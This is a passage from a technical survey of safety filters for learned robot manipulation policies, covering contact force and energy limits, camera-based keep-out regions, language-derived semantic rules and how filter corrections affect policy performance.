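He and Deng (2026), in *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, trained a policy to push a peg into a hole tilted by 17 degrees. The policy chooses small corrections to the path, the insertion speed and the controller's gain, which determines how stiff the arm is. Each task sets a permitted range for the gain and a limit on the force along the hole, which was between 6.5 and 9 N in training. The software clips the gain to its range at every step. The policy receives the force limit as an input and learns through penalties to stay within it, but the software does not enforce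 it.

The policy inserted the peg on 96.5% of attempts, but only 85.8% of attempts succeeded without exceeding the force limit. A controller with its gain fixed at the middle of the range managed 50.1%. The learned gain accounts for only part of this advantage. In the harder conditions, the policy beat the fixed-gain controller by 53 percentage points, while replacing only its learned gain with the middle value lowered its success rate by 14 points.

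Giving the policy the force limit changed its behaviour. With a limit of 6.5 N, 36.9% of its attempts succeeded within the limit, compared with 3.1% for a version that never received the limit. But this behaviour did not carry over well to unfamiliar contact. When the contact was 25% stiffer, success within the limit fell to 32.5%. When all the changes to friction, stiffness, position and sensing were applied at once, no method succeeded within the limit. The gain stayed within its range throughout, so the guarantee held even when the force exceeded the limit.

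The controller in *Manifold Generative Annealing for Contact Constraint-Aware Impedance Control Reinforcement Learning Prior* (He, Qi and Liu, 2026) relies on prediction instead. It simulates dozens of candidate motions, penalizes those that would break a limit, and checks the chosen one again before the arm moves. The task was to insert a rectangular peg into a socket 40 mm deep with 1.5 mm of clearance on each side. The limits were 30 N along the socket and 20 N sideways.

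All 30 insertions succeeded, and 28 stayed within the force limits. In the other two, the sideways force peaked at 28.31 and 22.81 N, which is 42% and 14% over. Both were among the ten trials in which the socket had moved but the controller's model had not been updated. The socket had shifted by up to 1 mm in each sideways direction and tilted by up to 0.7 degrees. Over a depth of 40 mm, that tilt adds about 0.5 mm, so in the worst case the shift and tilt together use up the whole clearance. The controller correctly checked its predicted forces against the limit, but it based those predictions on where the socket had been before it moved.

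He and colleagues also tested a version of ATACOM, which reshapes the policy's commands and is described in the section on clipping. It completed all 30 insertions but stayed within the force limits in only five, perhaps because the force in a tight socket is hard to write as the smooth formula that ATACOM needs. This version was adapted to the task and used a newly trained policy, so the result is weak evidence of how well ATACOM avoids obstacles.

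A robot can keep contact forces low and still fail the task. When He and colleagues removed one correction step from their method, the average peak load fell by nearly half, but only 11 of the 30 pegs went in, and most of the others stalled partway.

Their tests on a physical arm support Luo and colleagues' doubts about sensors. After calibration, 95% of the errors in the force readings were within 1.14 N. An error of that size is acceptable for a 20 N limit but a serious problem for their lightest task, tracing a path over foam while pressing with 0.8 N.

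In both studies, the force limit depends on the policy's training or on the accuracy of a model. A fixed clip in the fast loop would still be useful beneath either method, because it limits what the controller can request even when the training or the model is wrong.

### Contact with people

Some tasks, such as handing over a part, put the robot within reach of a person's hands. Speed and separation monitoring would keep stopping the arm, so standards also provide for power and force limiting, which permits contact if the robot moves gently enough. The limits come largely from experiments on pain. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace them to a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. For impacts shorter than half a second,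 the specification allows at least twice as much force.

A monitor has to act before the impact, so it needs a speed. Zanella and colleagues derive one by treating the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent the tissue. The robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest. The tissue is most compressed when both move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is v·m_R/(m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy lost by that moment is

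½·μ·v², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H)

All of it is in the spring, which stores F²/(2k) when it pushes with force F. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = F_max/√(k·μ)

What happens afterwards, including how far the arm bounces, does not affect the peak force.

The formula also shows why a trapped hand is in more danger than a free one. A free hand moves away and takes some of the energy with it, but a hand against a table can't, which is equivalent to giving it infinite mass, so μ rises to m_R. With a 3 kg robot and a 1 kg body part, μ is 0.75 kg if the part is free and 3 kg if the robot clamps it, which halves the speed limit even before any change in the permitted force. According to Zanella and colleagues, the specification's formula leaves this case out and only applies different force limits to brief and sustained contact. They recommend assuming infinite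 mass wherever someone could be trapped.

Römer and colleagues used energy limits of this kind for PACS, their path-braking monitor. In the handover task, the arm's kinetic energy had to stay below 0.014 J if it could clamp the hand and 0.265 J if the hand was free. For the feeding task, where a fork might touch an eye, the limit was 0.001 J. An energy T corresponds to a speed of √(2T/m), where m is the arm's effective mass. The table uses two illustrative values of m.

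| Contact | Energy limit | Top speed at 3 kg | Top speed at 7 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, clamped | 0.014 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Hand, free | 0.265 J | 0.42 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Eye, head free | 0.001 J | 0.03 m/s | 0.02 m/s |

The 3 kg arm has to slow to less than a quarter of its speed wherever it could clamp the hand against something. The monitor must therefore determine which kind of contact is possible. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, the higher energy limit applies only if the monitor can rule out clamping.

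The effective mass is a source of error in its own right. The specification estimates it as half the arm's moving mass plus the payload, so an arm with 12 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg load counts as 7 kg. The true value depends on the pose and the direction of impact:

m = 1/(uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

where u is the direction, J the Jacobian at the point of contact and M the matrix of the joints' inertia. Zanella and colleagues report that the simple estimate is often too high, which makes the arm slower than it needs to be. In some poses it is too low, and the arm may then carry more energy than the limit intends.

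Safe limits also depend on the shape of the tool. The tabulated force limits assume a contact area of at most 1 cm². For a given pressure limit, the permitted speed rises in proportion to the area, so a narrower tool must move more slowly. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites impact thresholds at the shoulder muscle of about 272 N for a cylinder and 168 N for a wedge. The monitor therefore needs new limits when the arm swaps a rounded gripper for a screwdriver.

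An energy limit also covers only the impact. An arm at rest has no kinetic energy, but with the spring settings used earlier, an arm stopped 10 mm short of its target can press on a trapped hand with 20 N for as long as the target stays there. *ContactRL* (2025) places a barrier filter on kinetic energy beneath a learned policy and presents it as a bound on contact force, but the filter bounds force only if the stiffness of the contact is known. An impact of 0.1 J peaks at 45 N on tissue that yields 1 mm per 10 N, but at about 450 N on a fixture a hundred times stiffer. A monitor for work near people needs to limit both the controller's force and the arm's kinetic energy.

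Another option is an energy tank, which the survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) describes as a way to cap impact energy and prevent runaway forces. The controller draws on the tank for the energy it puts into its surroundings and stops adding more when the tank is empty. This also limits a slow push, because compressing tissue takes energy at any speed.

### Gripper force

Grip force, as noted earlier, needs both a minimum and a maximum. For two flat fingers holding a part of mass m by friction, each finger has to press with at least

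N = m(g + a)/(2μ_f)

where g is gravity, a is any upward acceleration and μ_f is the coefficient of friction. A part of 0.5 kg with a coefficient of 0.4 needs 6.1 N when the arm is still. If the arm brakes a downward movement at 2 m/s², it needs 7.4 N, and at 10 m/s² it needs 12.4 N.

The minimum grip force depends on how hard the monitor's fallback stop brakes the arm. A grip that is adequate for the policy's gentle motions may fail during a hard stop, and the part then flies out of the gripper when someone is close. Engineers can set the grip force for the hardest stop the arm might make, or they can limit braking while the arm is carrying something and start each stop earlier.

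To enforce the lower limit, the monitor has to track whether the gripper is holding a part and block commands to loosen or open it except where release is safe. A check on the gripper's mechanical range, like the one in the commercial software described in the first section, does neither. To enforce the upper limit, engineers can cap the motor torque, as in the unattended training stations described earlier. The fingers' momentum also adds to the force on contact, so they should close slowly over the last few millimetres.

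A person's finger caught between a gripper's jaws is a clamped contact, and the force needed to hold a heavy part may be more than the finger can bear. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* found no standard that addresses the pinching and crushing hazards of multi-fingered robotic hands, so engineers who install these hands have to derive their own limits.

Sometimes no grip force can hold a part without damaging it. If the 0.5 kg part cracks at 15 N, the usable range is 7.4 to 15 N when the part is dry and the arm moves gently. A film of oil that lowers the coefficient of friction to 0.15 raises the minimum to 16.4 N, even with the arm still. The monitor can only reject that grasp, and the engineer has to fit fingers that support the part from below.

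## Envelopes drawn from camera images

A keep-out zone drawn in advance cannot protect a glass that someone later leaves on the bench. The monitor has to find the glass while the robot is working, and recent systems do this with cameras and learned models that interpret the images.

### From an image to a keep-out region

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe a safety layer called AEGIS that goes between a VLA and the arm. At the start of each task, AEGIS builds one keep-out region:

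1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and outputs the name of the object most likely to obstruct the robot, such as "red milk carton".
2. A detector that can search for any object described in words draws boxes around possible matches. AEGIS keeps the box with the highest confidence score.
3. Depth readings turn the pixels in the box into points in space. If the camera's focal length is 600 pixels, for example, a pixel 90 pixels to the right of the image centre at a depth of 0.8 m is a point 0.8 × 90/600 = 0.12 m to the right of the camera's axis.
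4. AEGIS merges the points from two viewpoints, discards the 20% farthest from their centre as likely errors, and keeps the largest cluster.
5. It fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points.

AEGIS encloses the gripper in a second ellipsoid. Its barrier function h is the distance from a plane touching the gripper's ellipsoid to the obstacle's ellipsoid. While h is positive, the plane separates the two ellipsoids, so they cannot overlap. The barrier program described in the section on clipping then corrects the VLA's commands in about 0.4 ms per step.

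Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they made by adding obstacles to LIBERO's simulated tasks. Across 1,600 episodes, the VLA π0.5 avoided collisions 17.1% of the time on its own and 68.9% with AEGIS. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because an obstacle the arm knocks over can hide the object to be picked up. On long tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

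Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, provided that AEGIS has picked the right obstacle and that each ellipsoid completely encloses the thing it represents. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to failures of these assumptions, and some to parts of the arm that AEGIS does not guard. Step 4 can break the second assumption. The farthest 20% of the points, which it discards, may be stray readings, but they may also be the handle of a mug. If AEGIS discards the handle, the filter will still keep the gripper out of the ellipsoid, but the gripper can hit the handle.

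Unlike a fixed envelope, one drawn from images depends on learned models to define the region that the filter protects. The filter's calculation is still exact, but nobody can test every image that might cause the models to miss a glass.

Engineers can limit the consequences of perception errors by using camera images only to add restrictions to a fixed envelope. If the vision-language model overlooks a glass, the arm may break it, but the arm still has to stay inside its workspace and below its speed limits.

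### Choosing what to avoid

AEGIS picks a single obstacle, and only once, but a cluttered bench may hold several fragile objects, some of which may move. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead treat every object as an obstacle except the one the robot currently has to touch. That exception changes during a task. For example, an arm that puts a bowl on a plate has to approach the bowl first and then the plate.

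Their filter, KNOWS, identifies the exception from the VLA's attention weights, which determine how much each patch of an image contributes to a calculation in a transformer. A VLA has many attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights. Park and colleagues found one head in π0.5 whose weights concentrate on the object the policy is approaching. KNOWS adds up that head's weights on each object over the last few steps, then divides by the object's area in the image so that large objects do not score higher just because of their size. It exempts the object with the highest score. If the top two scores are close, it exempts nothing and treats the whole scene as obstacles.

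Reading the attention head takes 0.8 ms, so KNOWS can update its choice at every step. Park and colleagues tested it on a version of SafeLIBERO in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds, and compared it with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updated it. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the robot collided in 76% of episodes without a filter, 71% with the fixed position and 27% with KNOWS. When obstacles were stationary, the robot collided less often with the fixed position (21%) than with KNOWS (27%), because the fixed position came from the simulator and contained no errors.

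The weakness of this approach is that the monitor is no longer independent of the policy. If the policy mistakes a wine glass for the cup it should pick up, its attention will probably go to the wine glass, and KNOWS will exempt the object that most needs protection. Park and colleagues measured how strongly the head focused on the correct object early in each of 80 episodes. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time. The score may well be useful as an early warning of failure, as they suggest, but the result also means that the signal KNOWS relies on tends to be weaker in episodes where the policy goes on to fail.

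### Guarding the arm and what it holds

AEGIS and KNOWS guard only the gripper, so the forearm can still knock over a glass. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, but not the elbow or upper arm. Each ellipsoid adds an inequality to the barrier program, which still takes only about 2 ms on a laptop processor.

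To measure the effect of the extra coverage, Agarwal ran the shield on SafeLIBERO's stationary obstacles with the same perception and controller throughout. The collision rate was 31.31% when the shield guarded only the gripper and 25.19% when it guarded all five parts. Safe success, finishing the task without a collision, hardly changed (51.56% against 52.88%), because the arm also left slightly more tasks unfinished.

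When the shield received the hazard's exact shape and position from the simulator, the extra coverage reduced collisions from 21.94% to 14.44%. Perception errors explain some of the 25.19% collision rate, but more than half of those collisions would have happened anyway. One possible cause is that the shield has to predict how the forearm will move when the gripper follows a command, and a seven-joint arm can often make the same gripper motion in several ways. Another is that the shield doesn't guard whatever the gripper is carrying.

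A held object can matter a great deal. A gripper that clears a glass by 5 cm will still hit it with a bottle that hangs 10 cm below the fingers. *VLPSA*, the system that follows a chunk as a continuous path, guards the whole arm and the held object as well. It also represents obstacles differently. Depth cameras and laser scanners mark the occupied cells in a three-dimensional grid, and the system then computes a barrier function h for all the free space by solving Poisson's equation:

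∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with h = 0 on every obstacle's surface

Here f is a negative function chosen in advance. For example, in one dimension, with walls at 0 and L and f equal to −2, the solution is h = x(L − x), which is zero at both walls and positive between them. In three dimensions, the solution is also positive in free space and zero at the obstacles, whatever their shape. The system therefore does not need to fit an ellipsoid to each obstacle. An ellipsoid around a hollow or L-shaped object would also block a lot of free space.

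VLPSA enforces the barrier condition at several hundred points on the arm's surface. A thin obstacle could slip between these points, so VLPSA enlarges every obstacle by the spacing between them. When the gripper picks up an object, the system adds points on a box around it, made slightly larger than the object in case it shifts in the grip. As long as the object stays inside the box and the grid includes every obstacle, the safety argument for the arm also applies to the object.

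The grid has to be fine near clutter, but a fine grid is slow to compute. Covering a cube 2.4 m wide with 1 cm cells takes about 260 ms per update, and 3 cm cells take 6.5 ms. VLPSA uses 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells around the task, which takes 8.5 ms.

The study compared four set-ups on SafeLIBERO, including a new run of AEGIS under the same conditions.

| Set-up | Collision avoided | Task success | Safe success |
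|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without a filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, held object unguarded | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Guarding the held object accounts for the rise from 76.7% to 91.2%. VLPSA avoided far more collisions than AEGIS but completed fewer tasks, so their safe success rates were about the same. Some of the failures happened because the VLA tried to pick up the wrong object and the filter correctly stopped the gripper from touching it.

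These figures are not comparable with Agarwal's, even though both studies used SafeLIBERO. Agarwal counts a collision whenever the hazard shifts by more than 1 mm, while the VLPSA study excludes contacts in which the visible surfaces never overlap. The VLPSA study also took each obstacle's identity from the simulator, so its results don't include any errors a vision-language model would make in identifying obstacles.

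### When the hazard moves

An ellipsoid fitted at the start of a task is in the wrong place once someone moves the glass. Agarwal's shield follows the hazard with optical flow, which tracks small patches of an image from one frame to the next. Every five control steps (about a quarter of a second), it moves the ellipsoid to the hazard's new position. It keeps the original shape and orientation, and assumes that the hazard stays at the same height. These assumptions hold if the glass slides along the bench but not if it tips over.

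The main test used six conditions in simulation. In one the hazard stood still, and in the others it moved at 50 mm/s in a circle, back and forth, or away from its starting point by up to 300 mm. On average, the shield reduced the collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27% and raised safe success from 29.35% to 50.43%. Task success was similar with and without the shield, at 61.38% and 62.93%. AEGIS, run on the same episodes, had a collision rate of 35.74%. Many of the remaining collisions were slight disturbances. When Agarwal counted only episodes in which the robot touched the hazard, the collision rate fell from 53.85% without the shield to 13.17% with it.

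On a small physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the shield and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the shield and 13 without. The reduction in contacts is large, but 16 episodes are too few for a precise estimate, and the hazard's path varied between episodes because a person carried it by hand.

The condition in which the hazard moved 300 mm away shows how much depends on knowing where it is.

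| Source of the hazard's position | Collisions | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 45.99% | 42.15% |
| Fixed at the start | 30.29% | 45.51% |
| Repeated detection | 30.13% | 45.83% |
| Optical flow | 22.44% | 56.41% |
| Simulator (exact shape and motion) | 18.43% | 60.10% |

The fixed and optical-flow versions described the hazard to the detector in different words, so this comparison does not completely isolate the effect of tracking. A separate test with the same wording gave a similar result. Collision rates were between 22.76% and 24.84% for update intervals from 1 to 20 steps, compared with 30.29% for the fixed estimate.

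Running the detector again at regular intervals hardly helped, because the system rejected any new position more than 50 mm from the last one it had accepted. This limit was meant to stop it from jumping to a different object, but it also rejected the correct position once the hazard had moved further than that. For a stationary hazard, repeated detection raised the collision rate by 8.81 percentage points, because the fitted shape changed slightly each time.

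Agarwal also measured how misplacing an ellipsoid affects the shield. With the ellipsoid shifted by 25 mm, the shield kept 92.0% of its reduction in collisions, and with a 50 mm shift it kept 72.6%. When the hazard moved away from a fixed ellipsoid, the shield kept 82.1% of the reduction at 25 mm and only 27.6% at 50 mm. The shield's typical error in locating the centre of a stationary hazard was 20.8 mm, so it can tolerate its own measurement errors fairly well. But a hazard moving at 50 mm/s travels 50 mm in one second, and a person's hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels that far in about 0.03 seconds. A shield like this can therefore protect a glass, but it can't replace the separation distances that protect people.

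*VLPSA* also describes its sensitivity to perception errors but does not measure it. Its guarantee requires the grid to contain every obstacle, but the cameras may miss an object hidden behind another. A held object may slip outside its box, and a fast obstacle appears in the grid late. The system also has to delete some things from the grid. It removes the arm, with a 2 cm margin, so that the arm does not try to avoid itself. It also uses boxes from a learned detector to clear the space around the object it has to pick up and the place where it has to put it, so a badly placed box could delete a real obstacle.

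Average results can hide repeated misidentification of an object. In six of Agarwal's 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave the same plausible but wrong name for the hazard, and the shield guarded a different object. The overall collision rate was 22.44% both with the model's names and with corrected ones, so a reader can't detect the repeated failure on one particular object from that figure alone.

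### Rules about meaning

The filters described so far only prevent collisions, but a robot can also ruin a laptop by spilling water on it. Training the policy on more varied demonstrations may help, but Cui and colleagues found that it does not fully correct errors of this kind. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns common-sense rules, such as not carrying a cup of water over a laptop, into limits that a barrier filter can enforce.

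Their system first builds a three-dimensional map from 50 to 200 images and labels the objects in it. A large language model then answers questions about the object in the gripper and each object in the scene. The answers produce three types of rule:

- Position: the cup of water must not pass above the laptop.
- Caution: the arm must approach the laptop more slowly while it holds the cup.
- Orientation: the gripper must keep the cup upright.

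To enforce the first rule, the system copies the laptop's points, raises the copy above the robot's workspace, and fits a smooth shape around both sets. This creates a column of forbidden space over the laptop. The system removes this column if the robot is holding a dry sponge. For the second rule, the filter lowers the limit on how fast h may fall. In one demonstration, the limit went from h² to h²/4, so the arm could approach the boundary only a quarter as fast at any given value of h. For the third rule, the filter penalizes rotation but does not forbid it, because a strict limit could leave the program without a solution, so the cup may still tilt.

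The language model can miss necessary rules and add unnecessary ones. When Brunke and colleagues asked it about each pair of objects separately, it found 99% of the correct rules in a test set of more than 50, but 40% of the rules it produced were unnecessary. An unnecessary rule is less harmful than a missing one, since it restricts the robot, while a missing rule may ruin the laptop. The researchers adjusted the prompt until the model reached the accuracy they wanted, so the results may be worse for unfamiliar objects.

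In the main experiment, a person steered a physical arm among books, a laptop and other objects. When the arm held a cup of water near the laptop and books without a filter, it broke at least one rule in 59.4% of time steps. A filter for collisions alone reduced this to 41.9%, and the full filter eliminated violations in this scene and all the others. However, Brunke and colleagues counted violations against rules that their own system had generated, so the result shows that the filter enforces the rules it is given but cannot show that the language model generated every rule that mattered.

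### Harms that are hard to write down

Even a rule that everyone agrees on may be hard to turn into geometry. If an arm lifts an open bag of sweets from the wrong end, the sweets fall out, but nobody has a practical formula for how they and the soft bag will move. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter trained to predict such spills from camera images.

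The filter relies on a world model, a network that compresses images into a list of numbers (a latent state) and predicts how each action will change it. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of safe grasps and 150 of spills. The researchers labelled the images in which sweets had fallen out and used the labels to train a classifier ℓ(z), which is positive when the latent state z looks safe and negative when it shows a spill.

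Waiting until ℓ turns negative would be too late, because the sweets would already be on the table. The filter therefore uses a second function:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. V is positive only if nothing has spilled yet and some series of actions can keep it that way. The states with positive V are thus a learned version of the viability kernel. Each latent state contains 98,304 numbers, so computing V on a grid is out of the question, and Nakamura and colleagues approximated it with reinforcement learning. The training also produces a backup policy that tries to keep V high. When a command would take V below a threshold, the backup policy takes over.

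In tests, a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet spilled.

Switching to a backup policy prevents spills but can also keep the robot from finishing its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) wanted a filter that would make small corrections, as a barrier filter does. They found V unsuitable because the classifier's output jumps at the edge of failure and is nearly constant elsewhere, so a safe action and a slightly risky one get almost the same score until the last moment. Their version, LatentCBF, adds a training penalty that makes the output change gradually. It also trains V on the movements of both the task policy and the backup policy, so that V is accurate for the commands it will score.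 While the robot is running, LatentCBF can score 7,600 possible actions in about 10 ms and choose the one closest to the task policy's command that does not reduce V too quickly.

In 60 trials per method, the unfiltered policy lifted the bag without spilling the sweets in 38% of trials and spilled them in the rest. The switching filter prevented every spill, but the arm stalled in 62% of trials, so it lifted the bag cleanly no more often than without the filter. LatentCBF also prevented every spill, and the arm lifted the bag in 80% of trials.

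Neither filter has a formal guarantee, because learned models supply the state, the prediction, the definition of failure and the values that the filter compares. AEGIS, by contrast, has a theorem that holds if its ellipsoids are correct. How well the two filters work depends on how closely the scene resembles the training data. The first filter still prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer than those in its training data.

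## How corrections disturb the learned policy

A learned policy is least reliable in scenes unlike its training data, and a filter's corrections can take the arm into such scenes. Suppose the gripper carried a sponge straight to a basket in every demonstration, but a box now stands in the way. The filter pushes the gripper 8 cm to one side. The wrist camera's view from there appears in none of the demonstrations, so the policy's next command is more likely to be wrong. If that command points back towards the box, the filter corrects it too, and the arm moves even further from the states in the training data.

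Mistakes then add up quickly. For example, a policy might output a usable command 99% of the time in familiar states and 90% in unfamiliar ones. If the errors are independent, the chance of 20 usable commands in a row is 82% in familiar states and 12% in unfamiliar ones. The arm stays inside its envelope in both cases, but it may never finish the task.

The same shift can affect a learned filter. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) describes a barrier function trained on uncorrected motions. In a task with randomly placed obstacles, corrections took the planner into regions the training data did not cover, where the barrier could not reliably enforce its limits.

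### Failure, oscillation and reliance

The most obvious result of this shift is task failure, but the drop in success rate varies widely. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) tested a robot hand that turns objects to requested poses. A filter meant to keep the hand from dropping objects made drops less frequent, but it also lowered the success rate from 95.2% to 91.5% at a coarse tolerance and from 75.6% to 67.2% at a precise one.

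*TAIL-Safe* (2026) even reports that adding a safety monitor raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 100%, with 50 runs in each condition. The task was to move an object to a bowl with a physical Franka arm. The tests included displaced objects and unusual starting poses, so the policy was often already in unfamiliar states. The monitor's corrections probably brought it back to familiar ones.

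Chattering is oscillation at the boundary that happens when the policy keeps requesting a prohibited motion and the filter keeps reversing it. If an arm receives ten commands a second and alternately advances and retreats by 5 mm, it shakes five times a second without making progress. In a deadlock, described in the section on clipping, the arm stands still instead. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that adding a filter to a stable controller can also make the system loop endlessly or drift away without limit. They tune the controller and the filter together to avoid this, but their method covers only linear controllers of linear systems, which excludes neural networks.

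Finally, a policy trained with a filter running can come to rely on it. The policy then performs well while the filter is on, but may fail or break limits once it is off.

### InteR-VLA: demonstrations that include detours

In *Intervention-Robust VLA* (November 2026), Huang, Chang and colleagues measured how much a filter reduces task success. Their method, InteR-VLA, uses better demonstrations to try to restore that success. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, with a barrier filter modeled on AEGIS (see the previous section). A Franka arm had to put a sponge into a basket or push a drawer shut, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path.

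For each task, they recorded 50 demonstrations along the direct path and then added 150 more of one kind:

- Direct: the same path again, with obstacles in view but not in the way.
- Varied: curved paths and paths shifted to the left or right, with nothing blocking the way.
- Avoidance: paths over, to the left of and to the right of an obstacle that blocked the way.

The table gives the task success rate over 20 runs in each setting.

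| Task and VLA | Direct, no filter | Direct, filter | Varied, filter | Avoidance, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Every run without the filter hit the obstacle, including the successes in the first column. The filter prevented all collisions, but with it π0.5 completed only one run in 20 on each task. The drop from six successes to one on the sponge task could be chance on its own, but the drop from nine to one on the drawer task makes that explanation unlikely.

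GR00T N1.5 was an exception on the sponge task, where it succeeded seven times without the filter and eight times with it, possibly because hitting an obstacle can also spoil the task, so a filter removes one cause of failure while adding another. The same VLA succeeded less often with the filter on the drawer task.

With either kind of extra demonstration, success with the filter was at least as high as without it. Every column used the same amount of data, so the improvement came from the variety of paths. With only 50 extra demonstrations, π0.5 completed the sponge task safely in at least half of its runs. The benefit also carried over between tasks. When Huang and colleagues combined 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task with 100 direct demonstrations of the drawer task, π0.5 closed the drawer safely 65% of the time, compared with 5% after direct demonstrations alone.

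Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for varied demonstrations. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in the direct demonstrations, p_ν the distribution in the new ones, and p_S the distribution the robot meets when the filter is on. If the new demonstrations make up a share β of the data, then

TV(mixture, p_S) ≤ (1 − β)·TV(p₀, p_S) + β·TV(p_ν, p_S)

where TV, the total variation distance, adds up the differences between two distributions. In this version, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap. With 150 new demonstrations out of 200, β is 0.75. If the direct demonstrations are at a distance of 1.6 from p_S and the new ones at 0.8, the mixture is at most 1.0 away.

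The argument works only if the new demonstrations are closer to p_S, which nobody can measure before the robot runs. It also treats p_S as fixed, although retraining the policy changes which states the robot visits. Being closer to p_S also does not guarantee a higher success rate.

The retrained policies still needed the filter. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of runs after retraining on varied demonstrations and 65% after retraining on avoidance demonstrations. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures fell to 50% and 35%. Before retraining, π0.5 hit the obstacle every time, so the higher success rates probably came from needing fewer corrections as well as handling them better. The success rates do not show how much each effect contributed.

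### Training inside the filtered environment

Another way to prepare a policy for corrections is to train it with the filter running. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) proves that this need not reduce performance in the long run. The theorem concerns reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

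It requires what the paper calls a perfect filter. Inside the viability kernel, a perfect filter has two properties:

1. Every command it sends keeps the robot in the kernel.
2. It passes on unchanged every command that would keep the robot in the kernel.

During training, the algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment. The theorem then shows that the robot stays safe throughout training, and that an algorithm that would converge in an ordinary environment also converges in the filtered one. It also shows that the best policy in the filtered environment, used with the same filter, earns as much reward as the best safe policy.

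The proof, in the paper's extended version (2025), compares the best value available from a state s in two situations. Let φ(s, a) be the command that the filter sends when the policy requests a. Then

max over all a of {r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ·E[V(s′)]} = max over safe a of {r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)]}

where r is the immediate reward, E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. On the left, the policy can request anything, but the robot carries out only safe commands. Because the filter passes on every safe command, the policy can still get any of them carried out. Both sides therefore choose from the same set.

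The second property, how permissive the filter is, matters most here. In the earlier wall example, the barrier filter with α = 2 allowed only 0.2 m/s at 100 mm from the wall, although the arm could stop from 0.54 m/s. A policy trained through that filter can at best match the fastest policy that obeys the lower limit. Raising α to 10 does not help, because the filter then allows 1.0 m/s at that distance, which is too fast for the arm to stop in time, and loses the first property. A perfect filter requires the exact viability kernel, which engineers usually cannot compute for a seven-joint arm.

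The other conditions are easier to meet. Training must start in the kernel, rewards must be bounded, and the algorithm must explore enough to converge. The dynamics, the reward and the filter must also stay the same, a condition that fails if the brakes wear or a new tool changes the arm's mass. *FAITH* (2026) trains humanoid policies through a filter so that they adapt to its interventions, but it also updates the filter during training, so the theorem does not directly cover it.

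Oh and colleagues tested the idea with approximate filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle. One filter simulated a backup manoeuvre before accepting each command, and the car never broke a safety limit during training. A second filter used a learned safety score and allowed some violations. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained by two standard methods without a filter. This supports the theorem, but a car that can always stop safely is an easier case than an arm in contact with a part.

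Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extended the result to two-player games in which both players restrict themselves to safe moves. In a simulated contest between four-legged robots, policies trained and deployed with the same filter beat those from eight other safe-training methods.

Only the theorem's safety result applies to policies trained by imitation, which include most VLAs. It holds because a perfect filter keeps the robot in the kernel whatever action the policy outputs. The performance result does not hold, because imitation trains the policy to copy an operator's commands, not to maximize reward under the filter. The operator has usually worked without the filter too, so the demonstrations may not contain the states that corrections produce. Recording demonstrations with the filter on would reduce this mismatch but would not make the policy optimal.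 Fine-tuning the VLA by reinforcement learning with the filter on could make the performance result apply if the theorem's other conditions held.

### Why a policy comes to rely on the filter

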